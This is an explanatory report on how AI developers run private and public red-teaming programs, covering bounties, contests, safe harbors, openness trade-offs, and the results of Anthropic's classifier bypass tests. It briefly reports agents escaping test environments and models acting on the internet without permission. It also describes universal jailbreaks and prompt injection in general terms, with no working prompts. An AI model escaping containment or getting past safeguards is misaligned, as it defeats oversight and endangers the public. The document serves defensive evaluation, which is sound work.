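# Private and public red teaming of AI models by outside hackers, and the consent and incentives it needs

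## What outside red teaming is and who is involved

Red teaming means attacking a system to help its defenders find its failures. AI developers, the companies that make or control AI models, do much of this work with their own staff. They also ask outsiders, including professional hackers, biologists, academics, and members of the public who turn out to be good at it.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red teaming back centuries and the term to the 1960s, when US military planners had a "red team" stand for the Soviet Union and a "blue team" for their own side. The term spread to computer security and then to AI, becoming less precise along the way. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues object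 that this leaves open which failures count, who should look for them and what happens to the findings. The six exercises they examined varied widely on all of these points. Practitioners also understand the term differently. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulated technical attacks, while others described checking in advance for harmful content. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's statement that its model "underwent red teaming" unless they also know who attacked what, and with how much time and access.

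### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful outputs or taking harmful actions. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. It can also add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for dangerous uses and block them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses both in its Fable 5 model, along with limits on access and later monitoring of use. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets past a model's safeguards.

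A jailbreak is a wording that makes an AI model break its rules. Suppose a parcel company runs a chatbot that must never be rude, and a customer finds a wording that makes it insult him. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only on one question about late deliveries, whereas a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests and would make the chatbot rude on any subject.

Developers worry far more about a universal jailbreak that works on requests about biological weapons than about a rude chatbot. OpenAI (2026) gives rude language as an example of a jailbreak that its public Safety Bug Bounty does not cover. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that works on biological weapons requests. To earn the reward, a tester must find a method that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions, which Anthropic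 shows only to accepted testers.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web for a user, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, rather than the attacker as in a chatbot jailbreak.

### From paid bug reports to language models

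Software companies have long paid outsiders to find flaws in their products. Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties* describes how this works. The company sets a budget and a scope, a written list of what testers may and may not test. A hacker who finds a bug reports its severity and the steps to reproduce it, and the company pays after its engineers confirm the bug. By 2022, the 22 most successful hackers on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programs for companies, had each earned more than $1 million. The custom of coordinated disclosure grew alongside these payments. Under this custom, a hacker publishes a flaw only after the affected parties have had an agreed time to fix it.

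Twitter applied this approach to AI in 2021. Users had complained in October 2020 that the site's photo-cropping tool did not treat everyone equitably, and the company's own analysis supported their complaints. In May 2021, it began to show standard photographs uncropped. From July 30 to August 6, Twitter (2021) invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for harms that its staff had missed, and gave them the model and the cropping code. Prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew (2021).

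The winning entry showed that the model favored slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. The runner-up found that it rarely picked out white-haired people in group pictures, and the third-place entry analyzed its preference for English over Arabic script in memes. Some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* says that the hardest part was writing a grading rubric concrete enough to compare entries but loose enough to admit harms that nobody had thought of. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the openness as unprecedented but judged the exercise far short of dealing with the harms of algorithmic bias. Twitter also risked little by being open, because it was already moving away from the tool and flaws in photo cropping are of little use to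 anyone who wants to cause harm.

Programs for language models came next. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 drew 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. Rethink Priorities reports one researcher's view that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing of value from the entries, mainly because of mistakes in the contest's design. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's bounty, later coordinated a mass test of several developers' models at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention. In 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered invited testers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet deployed.

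### How a model flaw differs from a software bug

The routine borrowed from software security fits AI imperfectly. The standard definition of a software vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes the broader word "flaw" for models, meaning any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

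Failures are hard to judge because a model can respond differently to the same request from one day to the next, and everyone expects it to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one message is almost no use to the vendor, but a report of an easy way to get messages past it is very useful. The organizer of a test therefore has to say how often a failure must recur before it counts. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a prompt injection attack to work at least 50% of the time. This excludes flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in five, which would still be useful to a criminal who can retry for free.

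Harm, too, is a matter of judgment. Whether a model's answer helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere, and that changes over time. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, uses the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell then, when the example assumes no other tool could, the scale would rate the jailbreak as serious. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today scores zero, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues point out that this room for judgment lets a tester make an ordinary error look damning, and lets a developer dismiss a valid report by claiming that the system is working within its normal error rate.

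A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting the faulty code. The developer of a model may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine what it is for, and how well this works is in dispute. Google has argued that disclosure programs are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right, since blocking one class leaves others open. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested leading systems in 2025, it found that safeguards had improved but that all of them could still be bypassed, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). A developer who tells a tester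 that a flaw is fixed may therefore only have made it harder to exploit.

### Four formats

Outside tests come in four common formats, though their names are not always a reliable guide.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of specified flaws. OpenAI has run one for conventional security holes since April 2023 and had paid rewards for 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In March 2026 it added the Safety Bug Bounty, for risks such as prompt injection that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities.

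A disclosure program is a channel for reporting flaws, and it need not pay the people who report them. Anthropic opened one in 2026 for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no reporting channel and that only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

A prize contest has a closing date and a fixed amount of prize money. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs an online Arena where people compete to make models break their rules. Its largest competition so far, on prompt injection, opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Twitter's "bounty" was also a contest, since it ran for eight days and judges ranked the entries.

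At a live public event, such as the one at DEF CON, people attack models at a terminal for a short session. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with limited time tended to stay with risks where attacks were easy, so risks where attacks were harder could go entirely untested.

Organizers also learn different things from each format. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) argues that bounties and disclosure programs uncover failures in systems already in use, while structured contests show how skill varies among testers and how tactics spread between them. Such knowledge about testers may be all a researcher wants, but it is of little use to an organizer who wants to know whether a product is safe this month.

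### The parties and what each wants

The developer wants to hear about a flaw before a malicious user finds it, but it also has a reputation to protect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside attack, which gives them a reason to play down a successful one. They add that a written record of known risks could help someone sue the developer later. Both report jailbreaks to developers themselves, so they have a stake in the dispute, but the incentive they describe is clear.

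The organizer runs the test, and may be the developer itself, a bounty platform such as HackerOne, a nonprofit, a specialist company or a government body. It needs capable testers and results that other people will believe. Capable testers are becoming harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that the company has had to work to hold together a community of about 15,000. Credibility depends partly on who pays. Anthropic and Google DeepMind help fund the $300,000 in prizes, and both are among the developers whose models Gray Swan stress-tests before release. A government organizer has its own aims. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists two, which are to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks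 and to help developers secure their systems.

Testers come from varied backgrounds. The top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Testers want money, credit, fair grading and freedom to talk about their work. They also want a safe harbor, because trying to draw harmful outputs from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue, report or ban testers who follow its rules in good faith.

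Red teaming can also harm people who never agreed to take part. If a working jailbreak leaks before the developer has blocked it, it may harm someone who has never used the model. An agent under attack may access a website or account whose owner doesn't know about the test. Gray Swan therefore runs its contests in simulated environments, checks beforehand whether an agent could break out of them, and bars any contestant who ignores an agent that misbehaves. Other developers are also at risk, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on theirs.

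People in computer security have had decades to work out what these parties owe one another. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) finds that AI red teams often lack explicit ways to hold anyone accountable. It recommends that they adopt computer security's limits on what testers may do, agreed publication dates, and legal protection for those who act in good faith.

### What "private" and "public" can mean

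A private test, in the usual sense, admits only invited or accepted testers, usually under a secrecy agreement. A public test admits anyone who meets simple conditions. But people also use the two words for other features of a test, and a sentence like "the model went through public red teaming" can run together four separate questions:

- Has the developer released the model?
- Who may take part?
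- Are the model's safeguards on?
- May testers publish what they find?

A model can be public even when its testing and the findings are private. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered a model already on the market, but only researchers OpenAI had accepted could take part. OpenAI (2026) made the bounty's successor a permanent program in July. Accepted researchers in that program must also sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information.

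AISI's work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent was more private. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI had access before deployment, including to "helpful-only" variants, which do not refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's two jailbreak programs instead cover released models with their safeguards on, but they differ on who may join and what participants may say.

| Test | Model released? | Who may take part | Safeguards on? | May testers publish? |
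|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bias bounty, 2021 | Yes | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Does not apply | Yes; Twitter invited the winners to present their work |
| Anthropic model safety bounty, 2026 | Yes | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program, 2026 | Yes | Anyone | Yes | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| AISI tests of GPT-5, 2025 | Not at first | Government researchers | Not in every version | OpenAI has shared an account of the work |

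Readers of test results most easily overlook whether the model's safeguards were on. A test measures whether the defenses hold if they were on, and what the model can do without them if they were off. Gray Swan keeps safeguards on throughout its public Arena but sometimes removes them in the private arenas it runs for developers, where it vets the testers and has them sign NDAs. A frightening result from a private arena may therefore involve something that no ordinary user could reach. Reassuring results from the public Arena don't show what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

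## Choosing how open the test should be

An organizer that lets outsiders attack a model has to decide which outsiders to allow. Programs fall along a range from private to public.

In an open program, anyone can send in a finding, as with Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks. A registered program also admits anyone, but people must first create an account and accept rules, as they did for Twitter's bias bounty. The organizer can then contact testers and ban those who break the rules. An application-only program lets anyone apply, and the organizer picks whom to admit, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their biology bounties. In an invitation-only program, the organizer approaches people it knows about, and nobody else can ask to join.

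The further an organizer moves toward invitation, the more it knows about each tester and the fewer testers it has.

### What openness changes

Open programs attract large numbers of people. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* says the network behind its Arena has more than 23,000 people and claims that their range of cultures and languages brings out attacks that a developer's own team would miss. The 15,000 that Gray Swan's chief executive mentioned to Kahn refers to participants in the Arena's chat channel. An organizer can't tell from either number how many people will attack a particular model.

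Gray Swan sells access to this crowd, so its claim about variety needs support from elsewhere. Some comes from ordinary software. Rethink Priorities cites a 2013 study by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, who counted 31 bounties that the makers of the Chrome browser had awarded for bugs they considered clever or novel. One outsider's attack also led to a review of an entire Chrome component, and the review found several more flaws. Finifter and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerns browsers, but it shows that outsiders found flaws the staff had missed.

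An open program can draw a large crowd with few skilled hackers in it. According to Rethink Priorities, fewer than 1% of the accounts on HackerOne have ever earned a cash prize. An invitation list can only include people whose talent someone has already noticed, so much of the value of an open program comes from a few unusual people whom the organizer would never have thought to invite, such as the Melbourne lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original Arena.

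Still, Rethink Priorities expects a small group of skilled testers with extra access to produce newer and more useful findings than a crowd would. Recruiting them is difficult because private programs usually require secrecy, which puts some people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty who said the topic interested them but signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

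Testers can leak jailbreaks or the developer's secrets, such as how it trained the model. Jailbreaks leak more easily from an open program, because the organizer has little control over strangers. A private program has fewer testers, and they have signed contracts, but it often gives them more to leak. Leaks from private programs are therefore likely to be rarer, though one could do more damage.

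Openness also affects the organizer's workload, mostly through triage, which means checking incoming reports, rating their severity and deciding what to do about each. Sophos' *bug bounties in the mythos era* describes how the security company's staff have to filter out duplicates, false alarms and reports on systems outside the scope. Valid reports have always been a fairly low share of the total, and AI has made the problem much worse by making poor reports easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used software project cURL, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026.

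A private program involves less triage than an open one but more work beforehand. Rethink Priorities guesses that recruiting and checking about 20 trusted testers would take four months of one person's time. An organizer with good recruiters and few engineers might prefer a private program, while a company that already runs a large bug bounty might find an open one easier.

Public trust is harder to win with a private test, because outsiders have to accept the word of a developer that chose its own testers. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as British prime minister, said "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework" in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. A trusted third party can help. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model privately in 2026 and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.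 Security experts cited the findings widely.

But AISI can only test what a developer gives it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. If a developer can choose which models an independent tester sees, the public should be careful about drawing conclusions from the models that were tested.

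A third party can also make a public contest more credible. In April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US government's AI Safety Institute would join its British counterpart in judging a contest on attacking AI agents. The contest was open to anyone, but the company running it wasn't the only judge of who had succeeded.

### What the British agencies advise

In September 2025, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, jointly published *From bugs to bypasses*. The post considers how far the disclosure methods of computer security can help with AI safeguards. The two agencies think that open programmes bring a greater variety of testers, that invitation-only programmes make the risks easier to manage, and that a hybrid may combine these advantages.

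They don't recommend one of these, and they list "How public and open should such programs be?" as a question for further research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They do say that before admitting anyone, an organizer should already have good basic security practices, define the scope clearly, carry out its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds. The organizer should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID.

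This preparation matters more as a program becomes more open. Suppose a developer knows that its chatbot fails in a certain way and opens a public bounty without fixing it. If 400 people report that failure, its staff will spend days reading their reports, and the one report of something new may go unread. A dozen invited testers would cause much less trouble, because the developer could tell them to ignore the failure.

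The agencies' advice draws partly on AISI's work as a collaborator and judge in Gray Swan's public agent contest and on its own safeguard tests, according to Professional Security. The agencies also caution that having a program does not by itself make a model safer.

### Combining public and private tests

Some organizations already combine public and private testing, and OpenAI does so by subject. Its public Safety Bug Bounty covers risks such as attacks on agents. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that the bounty excludes jailbreaks and that OpenAI handles biology risks in private programs that researchers must apply to join. Far more people can therefore look for ways to hijack a shopping agent than for ways to get help with a pathogen.

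Anthropic also divides its jailbreak programs by subject, with an application process for biology and an open channel for cyber. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that the severity of the risks explains the difference. They point out that Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged cyber jailbreak, within days of the model's launch. They think Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber and faced no such pressure over biology. The timing supports them, but there is also a safety reason to treat the subjects differently. Software companies can often patch a security flaw that a model has exposed, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a newly published pathogen.

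Gray Swan tests models without safeguards only in its private arenas, with vetted testers under NDA. This restriction makes sense because any tester can get harmful help from such a model immediately, even one with bad intentions and no skill at jailbreaking. A member of the public who attacks a safeguarded model has to defeat its defenses first, and many will fail.

Kahn reports that in both kinds of arena, the company also monitors the agents for signs that one has escaped its simulated environment. Arena rules require a human to be in charge of each agent.

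The public Arena also supplies testers for private work. The relaunched Arena has practice challenges for beginners, training certificates and a way for top performers to join paid engagements. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* advertises private testers whom the company picks from the best Arena performers. This partly solves the problem of invitation lists, because a lawyer with no background in security can earn an invitation by doing well in public. But the private testers will tend to be good at whatever the public contests reward, and someone who is excellent at hijacking an agent may not know whether a model's answer about a virus is correct.

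### Three designs for a bounty

An organizer that wants to offer payment has to choose a program design as well as who may join. In 2023, Rethink Priorities recommended three designs, listed here in order of how much it thought they would reduce catastrophic risk.

| Design | Who runs it | Who may join | What testers can use | What the organizer publishes | Estimated cost, apart from staff time |
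|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability bounty | An independent evaluator or a bounty platform | Anyone | The public version of the model | By default, every entry it considers safe | $500,000 |
| Judged contest | The developer, perhaps with a platform | Anyone | The public version | Entries, after coordination | $50,000 |
| Trusted-tester week | The developer, perhaps with a platform | About 20 selected people | An unreleased version or extra tools | Entries after coordination, or nothing | $260,000 |

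In the capability bounty, an independent group publishes a list of dangerous abilities and pays anyone who gets a model to demonstrate one that professional evaluators have not already found. Rethink Priorities preferred this design because precise criteria attract skilled people, who can tell in advance whether their work will count. The independent organizer also has less reason than a developer to play down a result.

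Public testers may be less careful than professionals. To find out whether a model can run an email scam, a professional will test it in a closed environment, but a member of the public might send the emails to real people. Rethink Priorities therefore wanted the organizer to work with specialists in dangerous capabilities and, if possible, get the developers' consent.

In a judged contest, a developer invites the public to make its model do things the developer has tried to prevent, and a panel decides which entries deserve a prize. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest worked much like this. The format is cheap and easy to run, but serious researchers may stay away if they can't predict what the judges will like. To address this, Adam Gleave suggested to Rethink Priorities that testers first describe the kind of flaw they hope to demonstrate, and that the organizer then tell them what it would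 pay if they succeeded.

The trusted-tester week follows the example of Hack the Pentagon, a bounty that the US Department of Defense ran on its own systems. Applicants would have to pass skill tests and a background check covering criminal records and past leaks of confidential information. About 20 would then sign an NDA and spend a week attacking an unreleased model. They might also get tools that ordinary users lack, such as a view of the model's internal activity or permission to train it further. Of the three designs, this one is best able to find a serious flaw before release, but it also risks leaking the developer's secrets.

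### When to stop

Rethink Priorities supported bounties but advised organizers to review each year whether AI progress had made this kind of testing more dangerous and how much access testers could safely have. It said organizers should not run bounties if models became dangerously capable and bounties seemed risky enough, which it thought possible but unlikely.

Alex Rice, then HackerOne's chief technology officer, argued against stopping when he spoke to Rethink Priorities. If a model can do something dangerous, he said, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably discover it anyway, and a bounty improves the chance that someone with good intentions finds it first. This argument is good when the model is already on the market, but much weaker when it is unreleased, because criminals can't yet reach it. The argument also doesn't help when the test itself could cause the harm,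 for instance if a tester asks an agent to copy itself onto other computers and it succeeds.

That second problem has become more pressing since 2023. In 2026, after models had acted on the open internet without permission during evaluations, the NCSC published a statement in which its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected. He warned that detecting an incident afterward would not be enough. Professionals had set up those evaluations, so an organizer should not assume that amateurs would do better. A yearly review also looks too infrequent when developers release several models a year, so it would be better to repeat the review before adding each new model to a program.

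### Whether the public should have a say

The arguments so far value members of the public for the flaws they can find. There is also a democratic argument for involving them, which would apply even if they found nothing the experts had missed.

This question goes back to a debate in the 1920s. The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought modern life was too complicated for ordinary citizens to have a useful opinion on every public question. He wanted experts to do most of the governing, with the public stepping in mainly to support or oppose them. The philosopher John Dewey answered that experts who don't hear from the public will end up serving a few people's interests. He thought citizens didn't need to be able to carry out technical investigations, but did need to be able to judge what the results meant for their shared concerns.

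By Dewey's argument, public testing of AI is a form of deliberation. Engineers can measure how often a chatbot gives tenants the wrong deadline for an appeal, but tenants know what happens to someone who misses it, and they may think a chatbot shouldn't handle appeals at all. A bounty form has no field for recording that opinion. People who test a system together can compare its failures, argue about which ones matter and take their conclusions to voters or regulators as well as to the developer.

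The format of a public test should depend on its purpose. Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge that opened in July 2023, collected examples of image generators producing harmful pictures so that developers could improve the generators. Leaderboards suit that purpose. At an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024, organizers combined attacks on AI systems with discussion of how the systems might be used in Black community life. An event like this needs time for beginners to learn and talk, or the few experienced participants will dominate it.

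Public participation can also be a sham. The developer gets free work, useful data and good publicity, and participants may never hear what it did with their findings. An organizer that claims a democratic purpose should therefore say beforehand which decisions participants can influence and report afterward on what changed.

Private programs can even leave the public knowing less than it would have without them. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot posted its strange and hostile replies online. Akash Wasil told Rethink Priorities that the episode had done very little harm and had made policymakers interested in AI safety. If a company had paid the same users to report privately, many of those policymakers might never have seen the replies.

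The main reply to the democratic argument is that secrecy protects people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want more openness, agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media, because criminals could use it to collect dangerous information before developers block it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Journalists sometimes accept the same reasoning. A New York Times reporter watched AISI's staff get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and the newspaper agreed not to name the system. The organizer also has a duty to the people an anthrax attack would kill, even if they took no part in any deliberation.

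But this reply justifies less secrecy than developers usually ask for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current NDAs do more for developers' reputations than for public safety, since they can keep a jailbreak secret even after the developer has fixed it. Policymakers then can't see how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies respond. A citizen who wants to discuss whether a company should sell a model needs to know, for example, that its biology safeguard failed three times last year and that each fix took a month, but not how anyone got past it. Organizers can publish how often safeguards failed and how long the fixes took while keeping the methods secret, ideally with an independent body checking that the published account is true.

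### A procedure for deciding

An organizer can take these considerations in order, starting with danger, because a good turnout can't make up for a leaked weapon recipe. Workload comes later because the organizer can reduce it by hiring people or admitting fewer testers.

1. What is the worst thing a successful tester could learn or cause? If the system is an agent, this includes anything it might do on its own.
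2. Would the test create that danger, or does it exist already? Testers of a released model have the same access as any customer, though a prize gives them a reason to try harder. Testers of an unreleased or unsafeguarded model get something new.
3. Can the organizer contain the test? It needs a closed environment, live monitoring and somebody with the authority to stop everything. If it lacks these and the danger is serious, it should not bring in outsiders yet.
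4. Whose knowledge does the organizer need? It may need specialists, skilled attackers, people who will depend on the system, or some mixture of these.
5. How many reports can its staff check each week? It should fix the flaws it already knows about before it counts.
6. Who has to believe the result, and who ought to have a say in what follows? The answers determine whether the test needs an independent judge and how much the organizer should publish.

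The answers to the first three questions limit how open the test can be. Within that limit, the organizer should choose the most open format that its staff can handle and that attracts the people it needs. If one part of a system is much more dangerous than the others, the organizer can test that part privately and open the rest to everyone.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a newly trained model, which has no safeguards yet, could help someone break into computer networks. A tester could come away with a working attack on a hospital, and because the model is unreleased, the test itself would create that danger. The test should therefore be by invitation only. The developer might invite a dozen network security specialists, including some who have done well in public contests, and also ask a government institute to run its own tests.

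The model should run in an environment with no internet access, and staff should watch it live. If in-house trials suggest that the model can escape, outside testers should wait until the developer has fixed the environment. After release, the developer can publish what the model was able to do, without describing the attacks, and let the institute confirm it. A public contest can follow once the safeguards are in place.

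In the next case, the model is already on sale, and the developer wants to test the safeguard that blocks help with biological weapons. The worst outcome is at least as bad as before, but anyone with an account can already attack the safeguard, so Rice's argument applies. The program adds the danger that a tester will find a universal jailbreak and pass it on. An application-only program fits this case. The developer should publish its criteria for accepting people, so that a skilled amateur has a fair chance. It should admit biologists as well as jailbreakers, because a jailbreaker may get a long answer about a virus without knowing whether it is nonsense.

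The developer should also give everyone else a secure way to report a bypass. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that researchers turned away from a biology bounty have nowhere safe to send their findings. This channel need not offer a prize or reveal the test questions. Each year, the developer could publish how many bypasses it confirmed and how long it took to block them.

Finally, suppose a city council plans to use a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefits. The likely failures are wrong advice, rude replies and the exposure of personal records. The council can protect real records by having testers use a copy that contains only invented ones. Nothing testers could learn from that copy would help anyone commit mass murder, so the council can let anyone register.

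The council should try especially hard to reach people who claim housing benefits, including those who speak little English, because they will ask the questions that matter and will notice when an answer would make somebody lose their home. Sessions in libraries, with staff to help and time for discussion, would suit them better than an online leaderboard. If two employees can each check 20 reports a day, the council can handle 200 in a five-day week and should admit testers in groups small enough to keep weekly reports below that number. It can publish nearly everything, including residents' views on whether to use the chatbot at all, except flaws that would expose real records once the chatbot is running. Testers should report those privately so that the council can fix them first.

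## What private and public tests have found

The best evidence on how private and public tests compare comes from Anthropic, which has tried both on the same kind of safeguard. It tested a prototype in a private bounty in 2024 and invited the public to attack a similar system in February 2025. No private tester fully broke the prototype, but four participants got through every level of the public test within a week. The tests differed in so many other ways that these results don't establish whether the public is better at finding flaws.

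### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic calls the safeguard Constitutional Classifiers. The company writes a list of rules, or "constitution", about what its model may discuss. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and answers that follow or break the rules, and Anthropic trains two classifiers on them. One checks what the user types, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through.

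*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the private test, a bounty of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks. About 800 people applied through HackerOne. Anthropic had one of its models score most applicants' answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

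Testers had two months to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic told testers how the system was built. For most of the program, testers could revise a report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

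Testers sent in 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues applied a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. The most successful tester got answers to six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

One report seemed to show a complete success, but the tester had benefited from a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the system. The mistake let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, so Sharma and colleagues didn't count the report against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the text would have been just as useful to a criminal.

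The prototype also had an unfair advantage over any safeguard a company could sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. Anthropic later built a version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

The public test ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post with the same title as the paper, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels. Anthropic doesn't say outright in the post which version of the classifiers guarded the model, but it was almost certainly the later one, which Anthropic had trained specifically on chemical weapons. There was no prize at first, but on February 5 Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal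 jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's jailbreak borderline universal, because the tester had to supply parts of one answer and change the method considerably for some questions. It judged that the other two jailbreaks were not universal, but paid all four participants a total of $55,000.

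| | Private bounty, 2024 | Public test, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Selected applicants | Anyone |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Testers counted | 183 active testers | 339 who passed at least one level |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Feedback | One revision of each report | Automatic grading during the test |
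| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | Up 0.38 percentage points, if this was the later version |
| Answered every question | Nobody | Four participants, one with a universal jailbreak |

### Comparing the success rates

All 183 private testers could have failed through bad luck even if each had a small chance of success. If that chance, p, was the same for every tester, the usual upper limit is the value at which all 183 would still fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^183 = 0.05 gives a p of about 1.6%, and any rate below that is compatible with the private result.

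In the public test, 4 of 339 testers (about 1.2%) passed every level. This is below 1.6%, so the public and private results are compatible. If each private tester had also had a 1.2% chance of passing, the chance that all of them would fail was about 11%.

This comparison still overstates the public testers' success, because the private test required a universal jailbreak. Only one public participant clearly found one, a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a group of 183 testers would find no universal jailbreak 58% of the time, so chance alone could explain the private result.

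The two tests also counted testers differently. Anthropic counted only the 339 people who passed at least one level of the public test, though 13,960 people tried it. Of everyone who tried, only 0.03% passed every level. The private count of 183 includes anyone who made a modest effort, even if they never got a single answer.

Counting hours instead of people can change the conclusion. At the public test's rate of four successes in 3,700 hours, we would expect about five in the private test's 4,720 hours. If successes arrived at random at that rate, the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. If we count only the universal jailbreak, we would expect 1.3 successes, and the chance of finding none rises to 28%. Supporters and opponents of public testing could therefore each choose the calculation that favors their view.

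None of these calculations isolates the effect of openness. They assume that both groups were equally skilled, worked equally hard and attacked the same system, but the tests differed in all three respects. Anthropic picked its private testers partly for their experience, while the 339 public testers were the people in a much larger group who passed a level. Private testers spent an average of 26 hours each and public testers 11. Most importantly, the prototype refused so much that an attack that failed against it might have worked against the later version.

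The public testers also got faster feedback. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic notes that this made their task far easier than a real attacker's. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and updated the safeguard once it understood what they were doing.

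To measure the effect of openness, a developer would have to give both groups the same version of the safeguard and the same questions, feedback and prizes, during the same weeks. It would also have to decide in advance what counts as a success.

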